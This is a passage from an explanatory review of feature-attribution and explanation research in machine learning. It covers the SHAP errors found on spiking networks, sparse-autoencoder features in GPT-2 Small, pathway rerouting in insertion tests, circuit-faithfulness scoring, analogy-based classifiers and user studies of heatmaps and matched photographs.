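The theorem concerns what people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Recent work by Sarpong and Commey overstates the theorem by describing it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem doesn't apply to a method that gives up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity, building its attributions up from very simple functions. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank the internal parts of a language model by learning which ones best preserve its behaviour on a chosen task. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method because only the order of the scores matters and because the method optimises a defined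 task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This is a fair reply, but a ranking can still be wrong when the theorem doesn't apply.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate result, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes a ranking, not scores that add up.) This is because equally good models can rely on different features, as in the earlier example where one model used x1 and the other used its copy, x2.

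Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a broader negative result that also covers the plain gradient. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Their conclusion that such explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about complex models is too strong, since a gradient still rules out every model with a different gradient at the input being explained.

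Their positive results are more useful. Gradients become informative if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too quickly, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. The curve g(x) = x(3 − 2x) shows why such limits help. Its slope at x = 1 is −1, but that alone doesn't establish how g behaves over any fixed distance. If we also know that the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of x, we can conclude that g falls from x = 0.75 to x = 1.25. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits along with their explanations, or provide explanations that hold throughout a region around the input.

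## Attributions checked against the inside of the model

Researchers usually test an attribution by changing a network's input and watching its output. Sometimes they also know or can alter part of the calculation inside the network, and can check whether the attribution agrees with it.

### Pixels that cannot affect the answer

The clearest case is an input with no working connection to the rest of the network. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained networks that had such inputs to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits. Each network has one input neuron per pixel (784 in total), a hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and one output neuron per digit. At each time step, a neuron in these spiking networks adds the spikes it receives to a running total. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets to zero. Otherwise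 it stays silent.

The weights can only be 0 or 1 in some of the networks, and −1, 0 or 1 in the others. If all of a pixel's weights to the hidden layer are 0, the pixel cannot influence the answer. The networks got 85% to 95% of test images right, although the ones with weights of 0 and 1 had to tell apart only the digits 1, 5 and 9.

Kar and colleagues scored the pixels with the SHAP software library and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was above a threshold δ or below −δ. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero weights to the hidden layer. This is the mean of the results for three sample sizes:

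| Samples | Time per score | Relevant pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 s | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 s | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 s | 36.95% |

The paper doesn't report the value of δ, which of the library's estimators it used, or which of its 12 networks it tested. One sentence also suggests that the percentages are instead the share of unconnected pixels that SHAP marked as relevant.

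### Where the false scores come from

Exact interventional Shapley values cannot produce this error, because they are zero for any feature that never affects the output. The threshold alone cannot produce it either, because a score of zero is never above δ or below −δ.

The conditional version of SHAP could produce this error, because an unconnected pixel in the middle of a pen stroke usually has the same brightness as its connected neighbours and so carries information about the output. But *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) notes that sampling estimators that work on any model typically use the interventional version, and the SHAP library's documentation describes KernelSHAP this way. The error also fell as the number of samples increased, whereas more samples wouldn't remove the credit that the conditional version gives to unused pixels.

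The most likely source is therefore estimation, because KernelSHAP fits its regression to only a sample of the coalitions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, outputs 0 otherwise, and ignores x3. For the case (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the exact SHAP values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample contains only the coalitions {x1} and {x2}, the output is 0 for both, so the regression gives x1 and x2 scores of 0. The scores must add up to 1, so x3 gets a score of 1. With all six partial coalitions in the sample, the regression gives the exact values.

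Another estimator reveals the features in random orders and averages the change in output as each one appears. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes it as the most straightforward method. Revealing x3 never changes the output, so this estimator gives x3 exactly zero, however few orders it uses. The false scores therefore suggest that Kar and colleagues used a regression-based estimator. Random encoding could also explain the scores, because some of the networks turn brightness into random spikes. If the software drew new spikes for every run, the output could change for reasons unrelated to the pixel.

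The threshold probably made the error look worse than it was. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many samples should make it about ten times smaller. Yet the share of unconnected pixels fell only from 57% to 37%. A very small threshold δ could explain this, since even tiny errors would exceed it.

The library's default settings don't solve the problem. For 784 pixels, KernelSHAP draws 3,616 samples, about a third of the smallest number tested. Since version 0.47.0, it has also kept only 10 features by default, which limits false positives but gives a score of zero to almost every pixel that matters.

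So a non-zero score from SHAP software doesn't prove that a network uses a feature, although a non-zero exact interventional value would. The test detects only non-zero scores for unconnected pixels and doesn't show whether the scores of connected pixels are right. Kar and colleagues propose using minimal sufficient sets of pixels instead, and prove that these sets never include an unconnected pixel. But their sets contained 98 to 437 pixels on average, and each took between three minutes and an hour to find with the faster of their two methods. Anyone who can see the weights could instead delete the unconnected pixels from SHAP's list.

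### SHAP on features inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scores features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, rather than single neurons, which superposition makes hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to encode a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the vector from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

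The dictionary had 32,768 features for the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then steered 116 features that the linear classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of the sentences. Steering means adding a chosen amount to one feature while the language model runs, then rebuilding the internal vector from the edited features. They measured the effect as the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

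The table shows the rank correlation between each attribution and the effect of steering. A value of 1 means both rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The size column ignores signs.

| Classifier | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | the classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Nonlinear (small neural network) | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
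| Nonlinear (small neural network) | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

For both classifiers, features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only moderate. With 116 features, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.256 is about 0.08 to 0.42. Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients scores correlated significantly with the direction of the effects. The linear classifier's plain weights predicted direction much better.

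### How averaging loses the direction

The SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, and this largely explains the result for direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is

weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences).

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, and its average activation is 0.48 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.50 in the background. Its average SHAP score is −0.04, even though increasing the feature's activation raises the classifier's output. Another random background with an average of 0.46 would give +0.04.

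The −0.054 is therefore weak evidence of whether SHAP gets the direction right for a single sentence. Dividing each score by the difference in activation would recover the weight, just as dividing by the distance from the baseline would have corrected the reading of scores in Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse experiments. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP scores for 100 individual sentences, this time by setting features to zero. Among the features active in each sentence, the average correlation for direction was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the nonlinear one. Both correlations are better than with the averaged scores but still low.

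The comparison also involves two different systems, since SHAP explained the classifiers but steering measured effects in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, to test whether the attributions identify what matters in the language model. But a classifier may rely on a feature that merely accompanies positive reviews, even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. An attribution could then be completely faithful to the classifier and still fail this test.

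In another experiment, the researchers either added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, then checked whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features. SHAP may therefore fail to show the effect of something missing from a text.

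For the nonlinear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far better than with the effects of steering. So when several attribution methods highlight the same features, that is weak evidence that the language model depends on them.

### The right answer by another route

The insertion test is a common way to check an attribution map for an image. The tester starts with a blank image, adds the photograph's pixels from highest to lowest score, and records the network's probability for its original answer at each step. The insertion score is the average of these probabilities. A high score shows that the top pixels are enough to restore the original answer, but *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that the network may reach that answer differently than it did with the full photograph.

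They built maps by directly optimising the insertion score, then looked at the network's last convolutional layer, whose channels each respond to a learned pattern. For each photograph, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the original answer most, until its probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The table shows each map's original insertion score and the share of it that remained, for two image networks:

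| Map | VGG16: score | VGG16: share kept | ResNet-50: score | ResNet-50: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 39% | 0.563 | 43% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 36% | 0.154 | 34% |
| Optimised | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |
| Optimised, with constraint | 0.512 | 36% | 0.590 | 42% |

Switching off the channels that originally supported the answer cut the scores of Grad-CAM's maps by more than half, so the model had recovered the answer from these maps mainly through those channels. The optimised maps lost only about a fifth of their score, so most of it came through other channels. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 barely changed any map's score, so the losses depended on which channels were switched off.

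Even when it started from a completely black image instead of a photograph, the optimisation made the convolutional networks give a requested answer in 93% to 100% of trials. The mask blends black with another plain colour, so it can form a pattern that the network recognises.

The constraint in the last row of the table blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. In both networks, it removed the rerouting, and the maps still scored higher than Grad-CAM's. It also cut the success rate on black images to 0.1%.

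The ordinary maps that Zhang and McMillan tested all showed less rerouting. They kept roughly 34% to 46% of their scores, although researchers haven't agreed on the share above which a map counts as unfaithful. The result is mainly a warning about evaluation, because a method can score highest on an insertion test by making the network process the input in an unusual way, especially if its designers tuned it for that test. Zhang and McMillan didn't test LIME or SHAP, which also rely on the network's outputs for altered inputs.

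The evidence is weaker for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When Zhang and McMillan hid parts of the image instead of switching off channels in a small image transformer, the optimised maps kept 45% of their score, while an ordinary method, AttnLRP, kept 47%. The optimised maps still stood out only in the tests with black images and in a comparison of internal values.

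### When the score prefers the worse circuit

To explain how the channels that matter work together, researchers look for a circuit, a set of internal components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with "Mary", and one published circuit for this task has 963 connections. A circuit resembles a matching trace more than an attribution does, because it identifies the internal parts that produced the output. But a network doesn't record its circuits, so researchers have to infer them and then score their guesses.

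A common way to score a circuit's faithfulness is to keep the circuit running and replace the signals from everything outside it with signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros. The score is higher when the output probabilities stay closer to those of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits of equal size. On most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the intact model's answer more often on 100 new prompts.

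The comparison covered circuits that four automatic search methods had found for four language tasks. With signals from other prompts as replacements, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. In these pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by only about one or two percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in 100, so chance could account for some of the wrong rankings.

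A larger experiment shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Geng and colleagues altered known circuits for the same four tasks and compared about 50,000 pairs. When the replacements were signals from other prompts, a circuit that was at least five points worse got the better score in only 0.7% of pairs. When they were zeros, this happened in 21% of pairs.

They attribute this to the replaced signals that the circuit still receives, which make it run under conditions that never occur in the intact model. The score may then reward a circuit for working well under those conditions. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so the experiment shows that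 the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the model can determine its ranking, but not that they explain most of the errors.

Even the better circuit in a pair may not be the one the model uses, because two circuits can give the same answers by different steps. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour and did not test whether a circuit was the true mechanism. Neither they nor Xie and Al-Moubayed used a language model larger than GPT-2 Small, so it is unclear how far either set of results applies to today's much larger models.

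Steering a feature or switching off a channel can also create unusual conditions, so those tests are imperfect checks on attributions. The spiking-network test avoids this problem because a zero-weight connection has no effect under any conditions. But it can only identify inputs that the network ignores, and ordinary networks rarely have weights of exactly zero.

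## Classification by analogical proportion, compared with Shapley values

An analogical proportion is a statement of the form "a is to b as c is to ...", written a : b :: c : d. For example, a calf is to a cow as a foal is to a mare. A classifier can use such proportions to decide on a new case by matching it with stored cases, and the same comparisons can produce a score for each feature, as Shapley values do. Each case is a row of feature values, without the nested facts that the Structure-Mapping Engine uses.

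### When four items form a proportion

For a feature with the values 0 and 1, the proportion holds if a differs from b exactly as c differs from d. Of the 16 possible patterns, six satisfy this: 0000, 1111, 0011, 1100, 0101 and 1010. The pattern 0110 fails because the two changes go in opposite directions. When items have several features, the proportion must hold for each feature. *Using Analogical Proportions for Explanations* (Lim, Prade and Richard, 2022) describes the four animals by features such as "young", "adult" and family. Going from calf to cow changes "young" from 1 to 0 and "adult" from 0 to 1, and so does going from foal to mare. The family stays the same within each pair.

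Numerical features rarely match so exactly, so the proportion becomes a matter of degree. One formula, which Hüllermeier (2020) gives in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, applies to features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

degree = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)| if a − b and c − d have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

If a feature rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in one pair and from 0.6 to 0.7 in the other, the degree is 0.9. The degree for whole items is the average over their features. The formula has an awkward jump, because if a and b are equal while c and d differ by only 0.01, the degree is 0 rather than 0.99.

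### One triple that settles the label

Suppose a bank has records of three borrowers and receives an application from a fourth person, d:

| | Low income | High debts | New job | Owns home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | repaid |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | defaulted |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | repaid |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |

The proportion holds for all four features, so the classifier treats it as holding for the outcome too. It solves "repaid : defaulted :: repaid : x" and gets "defaulted". The explanation is that the applicant differs from c, who repaid, only in having high debts, and that the same difference separates a, who repaid, from b, who defaulted. A method that copied the outcome of the most similar case, c, would have predicted repayment.

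Swapping b and c always preserves a proportion, so the same triple supports another explanation. The applicant differs from b, who defaulted, only in job and home, and a and c had the same outcome despite differing in the same way. Both explanations describe the calculation accurately, but one draws attention to the debts and the other to the job and home.

Some triples give no answer, because "repaid : defaulted :: defaulted : x" has no solution, and others give a wrong answer. *Some recent advances in reasoning based on analogical proportions* (Bounhas, Prade and Richard, 2022) cites a proof that the inference is always right only if the labels follow an affine function. For features with values 0 and 1, this means the label depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd or even.

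The loan network that penalises only the combination of low income and high debts breaks this condition. It approves people with neither problem, people with only low income and people with only high debts. A triple with one person from each group predicts approval for someone with both problems, but the network refuses that person.

### Counting the votes

Real datasets contain many usable triples, so the classifier counts one vote from each and picks the label with the most votes. It builds no model in advance, so Bounhas, Prade and Richard, in *Analogical Classification*, call it "lazy", like nearest-neighbour methods. The list of votes is therefore a complete matching trace, but few people could read it. With ten yes-or-no features and every other combination on record, 28,501 different triples form a proportion with each new case. An explanation that shows one triple omits the rest,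 including any that voted for a different label. The majority label can also be correct when many of the triples that voted for it are poor analogies.

One remedy is to count votes only from reliable pairs, which shortens the trace. The pair (a, b) suggests the rule that high debts turn repayment into default, and the software can count how many other pairs with the same difference follow it. If 18 of 20 do, the bank can add that figure to its explanation. Bounhas and colleagues tested this on six small datasets, also requiring c to be close to d. Accuracy rose from 70.69% to 100% on one dataset and from 88.13% to 96.88% on another, and it did not fall on any of them.

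Bounhas and colleagues also propose looking for the conditions under which a rule applies. If high debts changed the outcome in some pairs but not in others, the algorithm searches for a property that separates the two groups. For the loan network that penalises only the combination of high debts and low income, that property would be low income, if the records include suitable pairs of low-income borrowers. An applicant would learn more from this condition than from two scores of −0.3. The method got 100% on the dataset where plain voting had reached 70.69%, but they want larger experiments to confirm its results.

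### What analogy adds to similarity

Hüllermeier argues that analogies can complement explanations that point to a similar case. The manager of a journal rated B might hear that a similar journal also has a B, but may think their own journal is slightly better and wonder whether the difference is enough for an A. An analogy can address this difference directly by comparing pairs of journals. For example, two other journals, one rated A and one rated B, are alike except that the A journal publishes 100 more articles a year, and another A journal differs from the manager's in the same way. Analogies can also show that a difference is too small to matter, by pointing to two journals that differ in the same way and have the same rating.

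One example uses real data on 172 mathematics journals, each rated A*, A, B or C and scored on five criteria such as citations. To explain why one journal got a C instead of a B, Hüllermeier finds three others, rated A, B and B, that form a proportion with it to a degree of about 0.98. The corresponding proportion between the ratings, A : B :: B : C, holds only if the step from A to B counts as equal to the step from B to C. Bounhas and colleagues use a rule for unordered categories under which A : B :: B : x has no solution.

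Hüllermeier sees an advantage in being able to draw the three cases from anywhere in the data, whereas a similar case has to be nearby and may not exist. But having so many triples to choose from makes it easier to find an analogy that fits well by chance. The other 171 journals form about five million ordered triples, and some that fit almost as well may support a different rating. A degree of 0.98 is more convincing if the reader also sees the best analogy for the rating that the journal didn't get. Hüllermeier describes the evidence as anecdotal, leaves open how to choose the best analogy, and calls for a study with experts.

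### Scoring features by counting pairs

Pairs can also show which features matter across a whole dataset. Lim, Prade and Richard (2023), in *Analogical relevance index*, take all pairs of items that differ in exactly one feature, i, and calculate

index of i = number of these pairs with different labels / number of these pairs.

An index of 1 means that the label changed every time the feature did, and 0 means that the label never changed. A feature with the same value throughout the data also gets 0. If a feature varies but no pair differs in it alone, the index is set to 2 as a warning that the feature may be redundant.

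Lim and colleagues tested the index on eight synthetic datasets with ten yes-or-no features, drawing a random third of the items in each of ten runs. They compared it with chi-square and mutual information, which measure how strongly each feature by itself is associated with the label, and with Relief, which compares items with their near neighbours. The table shows the percentage of each method's total score that went to the relevant features in four of the datasets:

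| The label is 1 if | Relevance index | Relief | Chi-square | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 is 1, and x2 or x3 is 1 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 89 |
| exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1 | 100 | 90 | 16 | 16 |
| an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1 | 100 | 99 | 38 | 33 |
| exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1 | 100 | 95 | 99 | 70 |

Chi-square and mutual information do badly in the middle two rows because no feature there is informative about the label on its own. The relevance index scores perfectly because of how the researchers made the data. If a formula without x7 determines every label, two items that differ only in x7 must have the same label, so the index for x7 is 0. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, an irrelevant feature would score about 0.095.

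The index also needs a lot of data. With 15 features that each had three possible values, almost every feature scored 2 in samples of 1,000 items or fewer because there were too few pairs, not because the features were redundant. Samples of 10,000 gave useful results, although they contain only about seven suitable pairs per feature on average.

Lim and colleagues also tested the scores on seven real datasets. For most of these they had no direct way to check the scores, so they trained a simple classifier on the four highest-scoring features and measured its accuracy. The relevance index gave the best result on three datasets, but it averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for chi-square, 75.8% for mutual information and 63.1% for Relief. On the dataset Monks1, where the relevant features are known, Lim and colleagues call the index's scores perfect, yet the classifier got only 41.65%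 right with the chosen features and 66.68% with all six. They acknowledge they don't yet understand such differences.

### The index beside Shapley values

In 2024, the index's developers extended the comparison to Shapley values and to Sobol indices, which divide an output's variance among the features. They reported that the relevance index suited synthetic datasets labelled by particular Boolean functions and also did well on functions common in real data, but that some functions were difficult for every index. Researchers can judge which index is right only if they know which features are relevant, so the clearest evidence for the relevance index comes from synthetic data. The relevance index outperformed chi-square in the middle rows of the table, but this doesn't imply that it outperforms Shapley values, which also credit features that matter only in combination.

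Exact calculations show how the measures differ. The index here uses every possible input, except in the last row, where x2 always equals x1:

| The output | Relevance index | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros |
| the alarm with a switch and three sensors | 3/8 for each feature | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 at (0, 0, 0, 0) |
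| x1, where x2 is a copy of x1 | 2, 2 | 1/2, 0 (interventional) or 1/4, 1/4 (conditional) at (1, 1) |

The two measures are nearly equal in the top row. They differ because the index gives equal weight to every setting of the other features, while Shapley's formula weights coalitions by size.

For the alarm, the index gives the switch and the sensors equal scores because it describes the whole dataset, not the case where all four features are 0. But in the pairs that include this case, the label changes with each sensor and not with the switch, which agrees with the minimal sufficient sets.

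When one feature copies another, the index returns a warning value of 2, which signals that it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two the model uses.

Reducing pairs to one number per feature also loses information. Suppose each loan feature has either the applicant's value or the typical one. The index is then 1/2 for income and 1/2 for debts in both loan networks. Like the ordinary and corrected Shapley values, it therefore doesn't distinguish the networks. The individual pairs do, because correcting income alone leads to approval in only one network.

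### Analogies for a model that doesn't use them

Bounhas and colleagues note that their explanations can be used with any classifier. If a neural network made the decision, the borrowers a, b and c show a pattern in the data, but the network may never have compared anyone with them. The analogy is then a post-hoc explanation and needs the same faithfulness tests as LIME or SHAP.

A method from IBM makes this explicit. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explain models that take two inputs and output the distance between them, where a small distance means high similarity. Their method searches a dataset for other pairs that meet three criteria:

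- The model gives them about the same distance as the original pair.
- Their members differ in a similar direction, according to a set of vectors that can come from a different model.
- They are varied, so that a reader can rule out incidental features that the original pair happens to share.

For example, the model gave a distance of 0.38 between two sentences, one about a man playing a harp and one about a man playing a keyboard. The top three analogies were a pair about playing hackysack and playing a keyboard (0.40), a pair about women running and two women running (0.19), and a pair about the rules of cricket (0.59). Deleting these pairs from the dataset would not change the 0.38, so they are not part of the computation.

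Ramamurthy and colleagues measure fidelity by comparing the model's average distance for the analogies with its distance for the original pair. The three distances here average 0.39, which is almost perfect by this measure because the original pair's distance is 0.38, although two of the three are far from that value. The search also selects pairs partly for having the right distance, so a low error shows that it found such pairs but doesn't show that it found the reason for the model's output.

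The same paper introduces a feature attribution method for distances. LIME's linear model adds up separate effects for each input, so it cannot represent a distance that depends on how the inputs differ. Its method instead fits a quadratic formula in those differences. In the harp example, "harp" and "keyboard" each add to the distance, and a negative term for swapping one for the other partly offsets these increases, presumably because both are instruments.

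To test the attributions, the researchers used each explanation to predict the model's distance for a neighbouring pair. On sentences, the average error was 0.245 for the quadratic formula and 0.462 for LIME. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the errors were 0.676 and 1.093. The model's distances on the iris data lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would have given a smaller error than either method.

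Ramamurthy and colleagues then compared analogies with attributions in a study of 41 people, most of whom had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. Participants saw pairs of sentences with explanations and predicted whether the model rated each pair as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Analogies and the full quadratic attribution both led to significantly more correct answers than three simpler methods, including one that showed typical examples. Analogies did slightly, but not significantly, better than the full attribution.

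The explanations came with numbers that revealed much of the answer. Participants who saw analogies also saw the model's distances for them, and the search had chosen analogies whose distances were close to the hidden one. Participants who saw attributions also saw the distance that the formula predicted. Ramamurthy and colleagues present further evidence that people who saw analogies used their own judgement too. Even so, the study measures how well people could predict the model's output with this help, which they could do without learning how the model compares sentences.

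## What people can do with matches and with attributions

Experiments on explanations usually give people one of two tasks. In some, people predict what a model will output, as in forward simulation. In others, they judge whether an output is correct or make the decision with the model's help, which tests whether the explanation makes them better at a job. People can do better at the job without understanding the model. For example, photographs of lorikeets can help someone reject the label "lorikeet" for another bird without showing how the network chose that label.

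### Heatmaps and similar photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people checked the labels that an image network, ResNet-34, gave to photographs. Each person saw 30 test photographs with the network's label and confidence, and said whether each label was right or wrong. About half the people worked with ImageNet, which covers 1,000 varied categories, and the rest with 120 breeds of dog.

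Some people saw only the label and the confidence. Others also saw either one of three heatmaps or three similar photographs. The first heatmap came from Grad-CAM and the second from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. The third came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The similar photographs were the three training images with the predicted label whose internal vectors were closest to the new photograph's. They were a post-hoc explanation, because ResNet-34 doesn't use stored photographs to choose a label.

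A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network mislabel them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
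| prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs scored significantly higher than people shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map, and scores did not differ significantly among the three heatmaps. On dogs, the groups shown similar photographs and Extremal Perturbation each scored significantly lower than the group shown no explanation. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, well above every group that judged dogs.

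Nguyen and Kim's team also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur. For ImageNet, a program that accepted labels above a confidence threshold got 80.79% right. People who saw only the confidence got 84.79%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.77%. Similar photographs also raised it by about four points. For ordinary dog photographs, people shown similar photographs got 82.88%, slightly above the program's 81.14%, while those shown heatmaps or no explanation scored below the program.

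On adversarial ImageNet photographs, people again did best when shown similar photographs, with 75.07% accuracy, about four points higher than when shown only the classifier's confidence. On adversarial photographs of dogs, they did best with no explanation. Both kinds of explanation tended to make them accept wrong labels, partly because the similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one.

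The prominent-object map contains no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. So the benefit of heatmaps on ordinary photographs probably depended little on how faithfully they represented the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. They also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for how well a heatmap covers the object, and found no correlation above 0.22.

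The team repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers:

| | Number of experts | Ordinary photographs (%) | Adversarial photographs (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 67.31 | 69.57 | 68.00 |
| three similar photographs | 6 | 78.45 | 73.44 | 76.67 |

The team calls this difference significant, but a t-test on the experts' average scores gives a p-value of about 0.09. The team also did not test a group of experts without an explanation. The result is consistent with the larger study but adds little evidence.

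### Two classifiers that match patches

Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen later worked with Mohammad Reza Taesiri on classifiers in which similar photographs do take part in the decision. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, describe two of them, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both work in three steps:

1. ResNet-50 turns the new photograph into a single vector, and the program finds the 50 training photographs with the most similar vectors.
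2. The program divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and re-ranks the 50 candidates by how well five pairs of patches match.
3. It takes the 20 best candidates and outputs their most common label.

The classifiers choose the five pairs differently. EMD-Corr compares each of the 49 patches in one photograph with each of the 49 in the other, which makes 2,401 pairs. It gives every patch a weight and finds the way to move the weights from one photograph's patches to the other's that minimizes the total dissimilarity, counting larger moves more heavily. The five pairs with the most weight moved between them decide the ranking. CHM-Corr first uses another network to find a counterpart for each patch. It then drops the patches that seem unimportant and adds up the similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

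The explanation shows up to five training photographs with the winning label and draws boxes around the matched patches in each. These boxes are a matching trace because the program used those correspondences to rank the candidates. The trace leaves out any photographs that voted for another label and how the program chose the 50 candidates. It also doesn't show what two matched patches have in common, and each patch's vector may depend on pixels far outside its box, as in ProtoPNet.

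The table compares the accuracy of the two classifiers with that of ResNet-50 and of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the 20 photographs with the most similar vectors and does not match patches:

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| birds | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |
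| artworks and other renditions | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| adversarial changes | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| a sticker that attracts the label "toaster" | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

Matching patches lowers accuracy by about one to three points on standard photographs and raises it by about one to five on the four shifted collections. The patches account for nearly all of the gain on artworks. With the toaster sticker on photographs, nearly all of the gain comes from voting among stored photographs, since the plain nearest-neighbour classifier already gains 4.26 points.

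Making CHM-Corr match five parts of a bird that people use for identification, such as the beak and tail, lowered its accuracy on birds from 83.27% to about 81.5%. Some of the patches it normally selects show only background, so a trace that is good for classification may not contain the matches a person would look for.

### The same photographs with and without boxes

Nguyen and Taesiri's team tested these explanations on 709 people, with about 60 in each group. Participants again had to accept or reject a label, but this time half the labels were right. Some groups saw the photographs that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr had retrieved, with the boxes hidden.

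| Classifier | Explanation | ImageNet (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | similar photographs | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr | similar photographs, boxes hidden | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr | similar photographs with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr | similar photographs, boxes hidden | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr | similar photographs with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

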